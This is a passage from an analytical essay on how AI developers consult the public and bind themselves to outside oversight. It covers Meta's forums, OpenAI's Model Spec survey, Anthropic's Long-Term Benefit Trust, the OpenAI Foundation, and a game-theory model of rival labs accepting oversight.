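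The disagreements were more useful. They clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. OpenAI's researchers, partly with the help of a reasoning model, turned them into proposed changes to the Spec, which then went through internal review. The company adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest. Reviewers considered risks that a participant looking at one prompt might not think of, such as a permissive rule letting someone manipulate voters on a huge scale. But OpenAI didn't check the final proposals with participants, some of whom might have changed their minds after hearing about those risks.

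OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* presents this kind of work as a way to help keep humanity in control of how AI behaves. The 2025 survey of 1,000 people is a small step towards that, because OpenAI can decline to adopt their answers and participants had no chance to discuss the document as a whole. According to *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI reorganised the Spec in October 2026 around five values, including faithfulness to human intent. The company couldn't have used the survey to choose those values, because participants had only compared answers to individual prompts.

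### Meta's forums

Meta's Community Forums come closer to the usual meaning of deliberation. Participants in the 2022 forum on harassment in virtual reality talked in small online groups. Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab and the Behavioural Insights Team, a consultancy, ran the forum with Meta.

Meta held two more forums in 2023 and 2024, this time about generative AI. Each had more than 1,000 participants from several countries, including some in the Global South. According to Landemore, the participants considered how open chatbots should be with their users, how chatbots should handle cultural differences, and how companies should retain data.

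Involving a university makes it harder for the company to rig a discussion, and a sample from 32 countries is a big improvement on one from the United States alone, but neither obliges the company to act on the results. Ovadya and colleagues classify the forums on AI as representative in intent but only advisory, because they inform Meta's policies and products without deciding them. Landemore wants Meta to replace the occasional forum with a permanent institution on the scale of its AI service, which reaches roughly a billion people a month.

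### Grading the power handed over

Ovadya and colleagues offer a scale for comparing these exercises. Their Democracy Levels, from 0 to 5, measure how much power over a particular kind of decision a company or other authority has passed to a democratic process. They borrowed the idea from the levels used for self-driving cars, where control gradually moves from the driver to the machine. Their running example is a set of rules on how far an AI system may try to persuade people.

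| Level | How the persuasion rules come about | Real cases at this level |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The company writes them alone. | Anthropic's 2026 constitution |
| 1 | The company asks the public for advice when it likes, then interprets the advice. | Anthropic's 2023 exercise, Meta's forums on AI, OpenAI's 2025 survey, the Oversight Board's policy advice |
| 2 | The public process produces finished rules. They take effect unless the company rejects or amends them under criteria it fixed beforehand. | None of the cases here |
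| 3 | The public process produces finished rules, and the company can't veto them if they are feasible. | None of the cases here |
| 4 | A binding process also starts automatically when a set condition is met, such as a plan to deploy a new model. | The Oversight Board's rulings on single posts |
| 5 | The public system also controls when and how such processes run. | None of the cases here |

Ovadya and colleagues graded Meta's forums, the Oversight Board and Anthropic's 2023 exercise, and placed the 2023 exercise "arguably" at level 1. They did not grade OpenAI's work or Anthropic's later constitution. OpenAI's 2025 survey belongs at level 1, because the company chose the prompts, turned the rankings into proposals and decided which to accept. OpenAI said that changes to the most fundamental rules were less likely to succeed, but that statement does not set a criterion for a veto. The 2023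 grants barely reach level 1, because they informed OpenAI about methods but left its decisions about models at level 0.

The Oversight Board's grade shows a weakness of using the scale alone. The board's rulings reach level 4 because Meta has promised in advance to obey them, but its members don't represent the public, as Ovadya and colleagues acknowledge. Two of the framework's authors worked at Meta's AI research lab, though it's hard to see favouritism in the grades, since the forums on AI got the lowest grade above zero.

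A higher level isn't always better, because a company that binds itself to the vote of a badly informed or unrepresentative group may bind itself to a mistake. Ovadya and colleagues therefore want anyone who uses the levels to also check the quality of the process, including whether participants were informed, whether strategic voters could manipulate it, and whether the company can legally and technically carry out the result. Anthropic's 2023 exercise would have been a poor candidate for level 3, since participants heard few arguments and the organisers left conflicts between principles for the model to resolve.

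Anthropic could quite easily have reached Level 2 just by publishing beforehand how it would edit the statements and on what grounds it would reject one. It could still have rejected a foolish or dangerous rule, but only for a reason it had given before it knew the answers. Outsiders could then have counted the rejections and argued about them.

### The choice of questions and participants

Critics such as Democracy Technologies have objected that companies leave their most awkward subjects out of the deliberations they pay for. Ovadya and colleagues offer criteria for testing this. They think the case for a company giving up power over a decision is stronger when the decision affects third parties, when those people can't easily opt out, and when the effects are big enough to justify the cost of consulting the public.

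The decision to release a dangerous model meets all three conditions. How a chatbot discusses politics is a weaker case, since users can often change the settings or try a competitor, although any influence it had on elections would affect everyone. Most of the questions OpenAI and Anthropic asked were about how a chatbot behaves in conversation. The companies mostly kept for themselves the decisions on which the public has the strongest claim, though they did not waste participants' time.

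Company money may also narrow what researchers study. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics* argues that prominent research on AI and democracy concentrates on selection by lottery and on deliberation, and that these ideas have inspired AI labs to fund their own research. The institute wants a broader agenda. A lab can easily add a one-off citizens' panel to its existing plans, but trade unions and campaign groups are harder to fit in because they choose their own subjects and keep working on them after a panel would have ended.

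National samples are another problem for companies with customers worldwide. Anthropic's constitution exercise asked only Americans, and Huang and colleagues warn that people elsewhere might have chosen different principles. OpenAI's survey covered more countries, but about a third of the participants lived in the United States, which has around 4% of the world's population, and all of them had to read English.

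A larger global sample would solve only some of this. Landemore expects regional differences, for instance between a Western emphasis on individual privacy and an emphasis on development and control over data in parts of Africa and India. A policy that averaged these views might suit nobody. For matters such as tone or political content, a company could set different defaults in different places, as OpenAI has suggested it might. But a decision to release a model that could help someone build a weapon can't vary by region, because a person in one country could use the model to harm people in another. Those decisions need a process that represents people from more than one country.

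### An assembly outside companies and governments

In their September 2026 essay, Landemore and Tang call for a citizens' assembly that would represent humanity's diversity and set the pace of frontier AI. It would be independent of AI labs and national governments.

They also exclude governments because Washington and Beijing are in a race of their own. Each government fears that the other would exploit any restraint, and American labs use the same fear to argue against binding rules at home. A lab or government would be more willing to slow down if it were confident that its rivals were doing so too. Landemore and Tang think this confidence requires verification and a witness whom all sides find credible. Evaluators inside the labs could do the verifying, but rivals distrust evaluators whom the labs hire, so the assembly is supposed to be the witness.

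Unlike the public consultations companies have run, the proposed assembly would have to convince OpenAI, Google and the Chinese government, none of which would control it. When Anthropic asks people for principles, it only has to convince itself that the answers are useful. If a company paid for the assembly and picked its questions, the assembly would not convince these outsiders, even if the discussion was excellent.

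The proposal still depends heavily on evaluators. Citizens could declare what pace is acceptable, but they couldn't inspect a data centre to check whether a lab was keeping to it. If a lab misled its evaluators, the assembly would put its great authority behind a false certification. It would be safer if the assembly, or a technical body answerable to it, also chose the evaluators and set the limits they check.

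Funding is the other difficulty, because independence from labs and governments rules out the funders with the most money. Landemore's August plan, in which companies host the first round and governments and the United Nations take over later, makes the final global assembly reasonably independent of the labs. It is less independent of governments, because the UN gets most of its money from them, with the United States and China paying the largest shares. The pooled fund that Rosenbacke and colleagues designed for an oversight body seems a better fit for the September proposal.

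The August plan had three tiers because Landemore thought time might be short. AI models would first question hundreds of millions of people and draft a statement within months. People would then deliberate with one another online, and slower assemblies could later confirm, change or replace the text. Landemore admits that AI models aren't neutral editors. The Economist had compared 25 of them with the World Values Survey. Their answers often reflected more extreme values than those of the average respondent across 88 countries, and covered a narrower range of moral views than people do worldwide.

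Landemore also accepts that a first draft based on the users of a few AI services would have limited legitimacy, but points out that men wrote most early democratic constitutions without women, and that later generations corrected this. The comparison is only partly reassuring, because women often waited more than a century for that correction, and Landemore argues for a quick draft because there may be very little time.

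Civil society groups are trying to build slower forms of public deliberation that companies don't control. *Could a Global Citizens' Assembly Rebalance the Nationalist AI Arms Race?* (Patel and Wilson, 2025) reported that a global assembly was being set up, but with climate as its first subject. The assembly now supports the Citizens' Track on AI, a campaign to put community assemblies and global deliberation at the centre of international AI governance. In September 2026 the campaign was running workshops to design a toolkit for community assemblies. For now, the most independent organisations reach far fewer people than the companies do. Anthropic interviewed 81,000 people in one week.

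The Democracy Levels don't apply easily to an assembly that starts outside every existing authority. It could fully control its own agenda and still be at level 0 for a release decision until a lab or government promised to take its conclusions into account.

### Learning and technical risk

Critics often object that much of the public is badly informed about vaccines and nuclear power, and so would do no better with AI. Supporters reply that assembly members get time, pay and expert help that poll respondents don't.

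*Public Participation is Essential to Decide the Future of AI* (Zhang, 2024) describes an assembly in which 40 randomly selected Americans from 21 states met by video over eight days and heard from eight computer scientists and AI ethicists. They discussed AI systems that used health records, images of faces, browsing histories and administrative data. Participants recognised trade-offs, such as the value of AI in diagnosis against the risk that it would discriminate. By the end, nearly all of them thought they could explain what AI is and does.

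That is a low bar, and it measures confidence rather than knowledge. Testing participants' knowledge before and after the assembly would have been stronger, ideally with a control group who didn't take part. A control group matters even more when measuring changes of opinion. Many of OpenAI's grant teams found that public views on AI changed often, sometimes from one day to the next. If support for a rule rises by ten points during an assembly, a news story may have caused part of the rise.

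Two of the grant teams found that participants became more likely to think the public could help guide AI. This may mean the discussions went well, but people can enjoy a discussion and overrate what they learned from it. The change in opinion would also suit a company that wanted goodwill more than advice.

Small assemblies are also an imprecise measure of public opinion. With 40 members chosen purely at random, the margin of error on an even split is about 15 percentage points, so a vote of 22 to 18 is almost no evidence of which side has a majority in the country. A survey of 1,000 people has a margin of about 3 points, but its participants have usually spent much less time thinking about the question. A sponsor could reasonably use an assembly to find good arguments and workable compromises, and then a large survey to see whether other people accept them.

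None of this evidence shows that lay people can judge whether a model is dangerous. But the limits that Xiyue would have assemblies set in advance can still deal with expert disagreement. Suppose one evaluator puts the chance that a model will help someone commit a mass-casualty attack within a year at 1 in 100, while another puts it at 1 in 100,000. An assembly can't work out who is right, but it can decide whether a developer must wait while any qualified evaluator puts the chance above 1 in 10,000, or only while most of them do. The stricter rule delays the developer when evaluators disagree, while the looser one leaves the public with more of the risk. Choosing between them means deciding who should bear the burden of uncertainty, and experts in machine learning have no special authority to decide that.

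Someone other than the developer should decide who counts as a qualified evaluator and choose the experts who brief the assembly. Zhang recommends that American public funders of science and the humanities pay for assemblies and for research on them, so that both are independent of corporate interests. Most of Zhang's participants similarly thought that government agencies and courts, not developers, should determine who is accountable when an AI system causes harm.

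### How often sponsors act on the results

Governments have often consulted citizens' assemblies. DemocracyNext (DemNext) cites an OECD count of almost 600 assemblies for public decisions by November 2021, on subjects from abortion to urban planning. The count doesn't show how often governments followed the assemblies' recommendations.

France's Citizens' Convention on Climate, whose 150 members made 149 proposals, is one of the better-known tests. *Leaping Beyond the Intelligence Curse*, an essay in favour of government by lottery, says more than 60% of the proposals, or at least 90, became policy. This is an advocate's figure, and like the Oversight Board's 75% it may count weakened or minor measures in full. One famous case also doesn't show what happened to the results of several hundred others.

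The companies' deliberation exercises were experiments, and it would be unfair to expect a company to rewrite its products after each one. But three years after the first, neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had announced in advance what share of the public's answers it would accept, or on what grounds it would reject any.

A government that ignores its citizens' assembly also risks losing votes. Most customers of an AI company probably don't know that it has consulted the public. Those who do know, and who dislike what OpenAI did with its survey, can study the data it released or switch to Claude or Meta AI, but Anthropic and Meta haven't offered the public more than a consultation either.

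## Legal powers that bind the company, and what happens when it changes its mind

OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all kept the right to ignore what the public told them. A developer that wants to give up that right has to let somebody else enforce its promise before it knows which rulings it will dislike. Legal instruments differ a lot in how easily the company can get out of them.

### Six instruments

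The table starts with the promise that is easiest to withdraw and ends with the hardest.

| Instrument | Who can enforce it | How the company can get out |
|---|---|---|
| Public statement | Almost nobody | It announces a change of mind |
| Published charter or safety framework | The company itself, unless a law or another party's right of consent backs the document | It publishes a new version |
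| Contract with an outside body | The other party, in court | It pays damages, lets the contract expire or negotiates new terms |
| Trust deed | The trustees and anyone the deed names | It uses an amendment clause, or stops adding money |
| Special shares that elect directors | The holder of the shares, by replacing directors | It changes its charter, usually with the holder's consent |
| Condition imposed by a regulator | A public official | It persuades the official, or a successor, to relax the condition |

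This order ranks promises only by how hard they are to withdraw. A permanent right to be consulted would outlast a one-year contract granting a veto over releases, but the contract would protect the public better during that year. Drafting also matters, since a trust deed that the company can freely amend is weaker than a good contract.

Public statements have a little legal force. Regulators can pursue a company that deceives its customers, and shareholders can sue a listed company over misleading claims. But a company that sincerely promises oversight and later drops it openly probably hasn't deceived anyone.

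Frontier safety frameworks are more detailed than most statements, though often not much firmer. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic's scored highest, at 34%, and the median was 18%. Most companies used phrases like "may consider" for serious steps such as pausing development, and did not make clear who had the final decision. Some had weakened their commitments without a clear explanation. The scores cover only what companies wrote down, so some may do better in practice. But in February 2026 Anthropic dropped most of its pledge to pause, and nobody outside the company had to agree.

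California's SB 53 gives these documents some legal force, with fines of up to $1 million each time a large developer breaks its own framework. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a close reading of Anthropic's filing for a public share sale, puts the company's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 at $16.8 billion, or about $1 million every eight minutes. Stelling and colleagues add that it remains legally unclear what counts as a violation. A developer can therefore reduce its risk of a fine by making its framework vaguer, contrary to the law's purpose.

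An overseer that is a separate legal entity can sign a contract with the company that makes its decisions binding. Schuett and colleagues point out that it still can't force the company to obey, and that the worst legal consequence is a contractual liability. Suppose releasing a model two months early is worth $500 million to a developer, and ignoring the overseer costs it $50 million. The developer would gain $450 million by breaking its promise. A bigger penalty would help, but American courts generally refuse to enforce penalties far above the other side's loss, and an overseer loses very little money when a developer ignores it.

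Schuett and colleagues also describe a compromise in which the company's directors can override the overseer if they vote to do so by at least as large a majority. For example, if nine of the overseer's eleven members voted to block a release, six of seven directors would have to vote to go ahead. The company would keep the final decision, but a narrow majority of directors couldn't override a nearly unanimous vote by the overseer.

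A trust deed removes something, usually money, entirely from the company's control. Meta can't take back what it paid into the Oversight Board's trust, though it can decline to pay in more. A trust set up for a broad purpose, such as the good of humanity, has no beneficiary who can go to court if the trustees neglect that purpose, so the deed has to name someone who can.

Special shares let their holder act without going to court. If the directors ignore the holder's concerns, it can appoint other directors, who can replace the chief executive. The holder still can't tell directors how to vote, because they owe their duties to the company.

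A regulator's condition is the hardest to escape, because a public official must agree to lift it. Companies tend to accept such conditions when they need the official's approval for something else, so the opportunity to impose them may be brief. A later official may also care less about enforcing them.

### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic is a Delaware public benefit corporation. Its directors have to balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people affected by its conduct, and its stated public purpose of developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. This duty doesn't determine who picks the directors. According to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), Anthropic's main innovation was to give trustees a special class of shares, Class T, with the power to elect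 a gradually increasing number of directors. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes five trustees and arrangements meant to insulate them from any financial interest in the company.

Anthropic's founders helped choose the first trustees. Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) lists four trustees in office in late October 2026. Neil Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, chairs the trust. The others are Richard Fontaine of the Center for a New American Security, the former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke, and the Harvard physicist Christopher Stubbs. The fifth seat was empty. Anthropic wants the trustees' expertise to include AI safety, but these four are known for their work in global health, national security, economics and physics.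 Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks better suited to good governance in general than to AI safety.

The trust elects four of Anthropic's seven directors. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026, writing under a pseudonym) describes the board as it stood on 7 October, shortly before the share sale. The trust's directors were Reed Hastings, co-founder of Netflix, Chris Liddell, a former White House official, and Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis. Its fourth seat had been empty since Jay Kreps resigned in May. The remaining directors were Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Yasmin Razavi, whom investors with preferred shares had elected. The board could therefore split three to three, and the chief executive, Dario Amodei, had the deciding vote in a tie. For more than four months, the trust's directors did not hold the majority it was entitled to elect. The trust had the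 power to fill the seat, so it was at least partly responsible for the delay.

If the trustees believed that Anthropic was about to release a dangerous model, they couldn't order it to stop. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the company's filing explicitly denies them authority over daily management and strategy. They would have to learn of the plan and persuade the directors they had elected. If that failed, they could remove those directors and elect others, who could vote against the release or replace the chief executive, but the model might already be public by then. Anthropic must warn the trust before certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model. The trust would be considerably more useful if Anthropic also had to warn it before every major release.

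It isn't clear that the directors would decide whether to release a dangerous model. Kevin Frazier, of the University of Texas School of Law, said in *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) that he did not recall any explicit mandate in Anthropic's prospectus for the board to have the final say.

Outsiders knew much less before the company filed to go public. On 22 October, Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal report, still described a trust that could fill the board and block important decisions under undisclosed terms. Four days later came Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Together with Lichtenberg's account and a Reuters report, KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, it fills in several gaps:

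- The seven co-founders jointly control a single Class F share with 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of the three directors whom the trust doesn't choose. If most of them can't agree how to vote, the share follows the split among public shareholders.
- The Class F share disappears once fewer than three co-founders have remained in the company that holds it for 90 days. The board then divides into three groups of directors, each serving three-year terms, which makes a hostile takeover slower.
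- Employees other than the co-founders receive Class E shares, which vote only on certain limited matters.
- The trust's share has no expiry date. If it ended up with someone who had no commitment to Anthropic's mission, the directors would still have to follow the provisions on public benefit.

The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reported the founders' plan before the filing and noted that Anthropic's leaders had never had extra voting power. According to KSL, the trust's power over the board also makes Anthropic a "controlled company" under Nasdaq rules, which exempts it from having an independent committee to nominate directors. Anthropic has used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei, its president, on its nominating committee.

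The power to override the trust is the hardest part to determine. When Anthropic announced the trust in 2023, it said a large enough supermajority of shareholders could change the trust without the trustees' consent. Yoshino and Lemos complained in July 2026 that outsiders barely understood these powers. loops found no such override in the charter that Anthropic amended in September. Converting the trust's share into ordinary stock required the trust's own consent as well as supermajorities of other shareholders. The mechanism for dismantling the trust therefore had to be in the trust agreement, which wasn't public. That agreement reportedly also lets the company, and groups of large, long-standing shareholders, enforce the trust's terms. An ordinary citizen who thought the trustees were neglecting humanity would have no obvious way to sue them.

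Mowshowitz reads the October filing as allowing the founders to overrule the trust if the employees join them. Needing the employees' votes is a real obstacle, since it stops the founders from acting alone. But the employees work for the founders, and many presumably own stock that would lose value in a long delay.

The arrangement protects Anthropic well against outside investors, who can't elect a director against the founders' wishes. It protects less well against the founders, who helped choose the first trustees and control three of the seven board seats. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run the company only once enough founders have left. The trust therefore looks better suited to binding Anthropic's future leaders than to reassuring outsiders about the current ones.

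### The OpenAI Foundation

OpenAI turned its commercial business into a public benefit corporation in October 2025 and left a non-profit, the OpenAI Foundation, in control. The Foundation owns 26% of the business. Stokel-Walker reports that the Foundation can also appoint and remove every director under a memorandum with California's attorney general. The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can halt a model's release even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds.

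On paper, these powers go further than those of Anthropic's trust, because the committee can stop a particular release without replacing anybody first. OpenAI also made these commitments to a state official, while Anthropic designed its trust itself.

The people involved are less separate from the company, though, because many of the Foundation's directors also sit on the commercial board. Ellen Aprill, an emerita law professor who studies non-profits, told Stokel-Walker that in that position "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, sits only on the Foundation's board. Paul Christiano, who joined that board in September 2026, is a non-voting observer on the commercial one. Those appointments help, but the Foundation itself still has money at stake. If a delayed release cut OpenAI's value by $10 billion, the Foundation's shares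 would lose $2.6 billion. Anthropic's trust would lose nothing from a similar fall in Anthropic's value, because its share has no economic rights.

The committee also comes late in the process. An internal group assesses a model's risks and recommends safeguards, then Altman, or someone acting in his place, decides whether the model is safe enough to release. The release goes ahead unless the committee notices a problem and steps in.

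An overseer's legal power may be worth little if staff threaten to walk out, because the overseer can't run the company without them. OpenAI's earlier board dismissed Altman on 17 November 2023, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Employees revolted and investors applied heavy pressure. Altman was back four days later, and most of the directors who had removed him left. This wasn't a test of a safety veto, since an independent review concluded that a breakdown in trust, not a concern about safety, had prompted the dismissal.

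A power to halt one release may be easier to use than a power to dismiss the chief executive, because it asks staff to accept a delay rather than a new boss. Staff might still revolt over a long and expensive halt. It would then be very important for the overseer to explain its reasons publicly and in detail, because it would need the support of employees and perhaps the attorney general.

### Google in 2019 and Axon in 2022

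Google's Advanced Technology External Advisory Council lasted a week in 2019. It had eight members and planned to meet four times a year. According to Schuett and colleagues, two controversial appointments led to internal petitions to remove the appointees, and another member, Alessandro Acquisti, resigned on Twitter in protest at how Google had set up the council.

Binding power wouldn't have saved this council, and would probably have made the opposition fiercer, because the two disputed members could then have overruled Google. A contract that forbade Google to close the council would have kept it open with the same two members. A rule that members can be removed only for serious misconduct likewise protects bad appointments as well as brave members. Schuett and colleagues would address the problem earlier, by having a special committee with enough time and expertise choose the first members.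 Meta used such a committee for its Oversight Board, while Axon's own directors appointed its ethics board.

Axon's board collapsed in June 2022 for a different reason: Axon had not consulted it about the taser drones. The company paused the project as the members resigned, so their protest had some effect, but it also ended the board.

Binding power could have made a difference here if Axon had also been required to submit new weapons to the board before announcing them. The members could have rejected the drones privately, gone to court if Axon went ahead anyway, and kept their seats for the next dispute. Without that requirement, a veto would have achieved little. The board had only two official meetings a year, for which each member received about $15,000 in all, so it could easily have missed a plan the company didn't mention. Axon set up a new council in late 2022, but only to give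 feedback on a limited number of products.

### Conditions for a lasting body

Yoshino and Lemos want a body overseeing AI to have irrevocable funding and members from around the world. They want members to serve fixed, staggered terms and be removable only for cause. The body would have a defined remit and a duty to act and to publish its reasons, and the company would have to respond.

Schuett and colleagues mostly set out options and their drawbacks, but their advice on membership is similar. Removing a member should take a special majority and a special reason, and that reason must never be a decision the member made. They also think a board is more independent if it chooses its own new members. They warn that a board will lean towards doing nothing if it needs too large a majority, and that it can't respond to an emergency if it can meet only when the company asks. The Oversight Board's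 rules normally require eight weeks' notice for a meeting in person but only two days for a remote one, which would probably be fast enough for most model releases.

| Body | Secure funding | Fixed terms | Removal only for cause | Published reasons | Required company response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight Board | Partly, since its trust depends on new money from Meta | Yes, three years, renewable twice | Largely, since Meta can't fire members | Yes | Yes |
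| Anthropic's trust | Unclear | Yes, but only one year | Unclear | No | No |
| OpenAI Foundation | Yes, though its wealth depends on OpenAI's value | Unclear | Unclear | No | OpenAI must obey the committee's safety orders |
| Google's council | No | Google closed it after a week | No | It planned to publish summaries | No |
| Axon's ethics board | No, Axon paid its members | Unclear | Unclear | Annual reports | No |

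The Oversight Board is clearly the best of these bodies, but its binding power covers only single posts. OpenAI's safety committee can halt the release of a dangerous model but has few visible protections. A developer could combine the two by creating a body with the committee's power over releases and the Oversight Board's terms and publication rules. The developer would also need a duty, which Axon lacked, to submit certain decisions to that body before acting on them.

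Much about the two AI companies' oversight bodies is still unclear, which is itself a weakness. Aprill says it is very hard to know how well a company like OpenAI governs itself, because it has to make so little public. Anthropic could answer several of the open questions in the table in a day by publishing its trust agreement and the separate voting agreement that loops believes the trust has signed. The voting agreement might restrict which directors the trust can appoint.

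### Duties to shareholders

Directors sometimes argue that they can't hand real control to outsiders because they owe duties to shareholders. The argument has some basis in an ordinary American company, where directors who gave away decisions worth billions of dollars, with no benefit to the company, could face a lawsuit. Schuett and colleagues also say the law may limit how much power a company can transfer to an ethics board.

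The argument is much weaker for a public benefit corporation. Directors who let an overseer delay a release to protect the public are serving interests that the law requires them to weigh. Delaware courts will accept how directors balance those interests if the decision is informed, free of conflicts of interest, and one that some person of sound judgement could approve. Delaware also allows a company's charter to move powers away from the board, and investors who buy shares under such a charter have little basis for claiming that the arrangement surprised them.

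The same leniency protects directors who choose profit. Only shareholders can sue a public benefit corporation for failing to balance its duties. In a listed company, they need shares worth only $2 million, so many investors would qualify at Anthropic, which is expected to be worth $1.5 trillion. But few investors will sue a company for putting their profits first. The law therefore removes an excuse for refusing outside control, but it doesn't require any company to accept it.

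Companies that aren't public benefit corporations can also agree to some binding oversight. Meta, for example, promised to obey the Oversight Board on individual posts. It could tell its shareholders that the promise earned public trust at little cost to the business. A developer would find it harder to defend a veto that might delay its main product by a year, so the legal form matters more for that kind of commitment.

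### Answering to somebody

If these protections work, they also mean that an overseer may be wrong for years while nobody can dismiss it or withdraw its money. Bernanke needed a president's nomination and the Senate's confirmation to chair the Federal Reserve, and he testified regularly before Congress as chairman. He now depends on the votes of his fellow trustees to keep his seat as a trustee of Anthropic. Frazier calls the choice of five such people "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals".

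The usual reply to the objection that overseers are unelected is that nobody elected the chief executive either. At OpenAI, Altman or his stand-in makes the first decision on a release, and an overseer who owns no shares at least doesn't stand to make a fortune from that decision. This is a good argument for letting an overseer stop or delay company actions. It is less convincing for letting one choose directors, because that power can change the direction of the whole company. Delay also harms people, such as patients who would have benefited from research that a better model made possible.

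A developer could limit the damage from a bad overseer by making a halt easy to order but temporary. The overseer might stop a release for 60 days if it published its reasons, and renew the halt once. After that, a large majority of the directors could override it, but they would have to publish their own reasons, so the public would know who had taken the risk and why. A court or an outside arbitrator, rather than the company, could decide whether there was cause to remove a member of the overseer. An elected official or a citizens' assembly could appoint some of the members, so that the overseer no longer chose all of its own successors.

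## How one company's commitment puts pressure on its competitors

An overseer can stop only the developer that agreed to be overseen. If it blocks a dangerous model and a competitor releases an equally dangerous one a month later, the block has protected the public for only a month. Much of the case for one company going first therefore depends on others following. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) hopes for a "race to the top", in which developers compete on safety because one of them has shown that careful development can also be profitable.

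### Where the pressure comes from

Business customers could push a competitor to follow by preferring the developer that has oversight. Rosenbacke and colleagues reason that a hospital or bank can use AI in real decisions only as fast as it can defend those decisions afterwards. It would rather buy from a developer that can name who checked the model and who could have stopped it. But customers have to ask about oversight, and the answer has to matter more to them than price and quality. They care mostly about their own losses. A hospital has more reason to ask about wrong diagnoses than about whether the same model could help a stranger make a weapon, so customer pressure will probably spread oversight of everyday errors faster than oversight of catastrophic risks.

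The largest funds own shares in AI developers and in most of the companies that use their models, so one developer's disaster could reduce the value of their other holdings. These funds could vote against directors who refuse oversight, but so far they have mostly funded rapid growth. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite an estimate that Anthropic made computing deals worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026, and a company with commitments that large needs to grow quickly. Insurers could charge developers without oversight more, but only if they knew how much oversight reduces the risk and their policies covered the harm.

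AI researchers have more power than most employees, because few people can do their jobs and rivals would gladly hire them. SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) reports that 1,134 employees of AI developers signed an open letter on 28 July. A copy of the list saved by the GitHub user akrolsmir (*Pacing the Frontier*, 2026) had 533 signatories from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. Three quarters of the signatories worked at Anthropic or OpenAI. Nearly a quarter signed anonymously, perhaps because they feared consequences at work.

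The letter put little pressure on any particular employer. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, the signatories accepted that no developer could risk slowing down alone, and asked Washington to back an international framework. Amodei signed it, and Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the wording. Staff who agree with their bosses that all developers should act together aren't forcing them to act first. A resignation probably puts more pressure on an employer. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic days before its September pledge and accused the labs of "gambling with our lives", but his resignation put pressure on the company that was about to lead anyway.

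Press comparisons and published rankings put pressure on companies through their reputations. Stelling and colleagues argue that once one company makes a specific commitment, its rivals can't easily call the same commitment impractical. They also cite research suggesting that companies often respond to public scores when their reputation affects recruitment or relations with regulators. But journalists and researchers need something they can check, and a ranking based on company documents mainly rewards companies for writing good documents.

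When a firm says a rule is impossible to follow, regulators can point to another firm that already complies. They can do this only if they want the rule and can see what the complying firm actually does.

### A game between two developers

Suppose two developers must each decide whether to accept outside oversight. The table gives one developer's payoffs, which are invented for illustration.

| Choice | Rival accepts | Rival refuses |
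|---|---|---|
| Accept oversight | 5 | 0 |
| Refuse, if holding out alone costs nothing | 6 | 2 |
| Refuse, if holding out alone costs 2 | 4 | 2 |

When refusing oversight carries no penalty, a developer does better by refusing, whatever its rival does. It gets 6 rather than 5 if the rival accepts, and 2 rather than 0 if the rival refuses. Both developers therefore refuse and get 2 each, although they would get 5 each if both accepted. This is a prisoner's dilemma, which is what Axios called the AI race.

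Now suppose that customers, staff and journalists punish a developer that refuses while its rival accepts, lowering its payoff by 2. The lone refuser then gets 4. Two refusers still get 2 each, because neither looks worse than the other. If the rival accepts with probability p, accepting earns 5p on average, while refusing earns 4p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + 2p. Accepting is therefore better when p is above two thirds.

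The game has become a stag hunt, the structure that Landemore and Tang see in the AI race. In Jean-Jacques Rousseau's parable, a party of hunters can bring down a stag only if all of them keep to their posts. Every hunter prefers the stag, but one who doubts the others will chase a hare instead, because it is a smaller but certain meal.

Landemore and Tang's argument doesn't rely on an outside penalty. They think a developer that races ahead gains only a brief lead and risks a disaster that would hurt it too, so it does better if everyone slows down together. That belief alone would reduce the payoff for racing ahead from 6 to less than 5, but only if the developer holds it. A chief executive who thinks the danger is exaggerated still expects a payoff of 6, and only outside pressure will change that.

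A developer will accept oversight only if it faces a penalty for refusing alone and is confident enough that its rival will accept. Without the penalty, a developer certain that its rival will accept still refuses, because refusing yields 6 and accepting yields 5. With the penalty but only an even chance that its rival accepts, it expects 2.5 from accepting and 3 from refusing. A larger penalty reduces the confidence needed. If the penalty were 4, accepting would be the better choice once p, the probability that the rival accepts, passed 40%. But no penalty of this kind can reduce that threshold to zero, because it doesn't apply when both developers refuse.

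A company can supply some of the assurance by going first. If it binds itself in public, its rival no longer has to guess whether it will accept, and a rival facing the penalty of 2 does best to accept too. But the first mover can't be sure how much its rival will mind being the holdout. If the rival doesn't mind, it will refuse, and the first mover will get 0 instead of the 5 it would get if followed. Both refusing would have given it 2, so it does better on average by going first if the chance of being followed is more than 40%.

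The calculation assumes that outsiders can see who has really accepted oversight. A developer that publicly accepts it but secretly evades its overseer escapes the penalty and keeps the 6. So rivals need verification to trust each other, and everyone else needs it to know whom to criticise.

### The board that no rival joined

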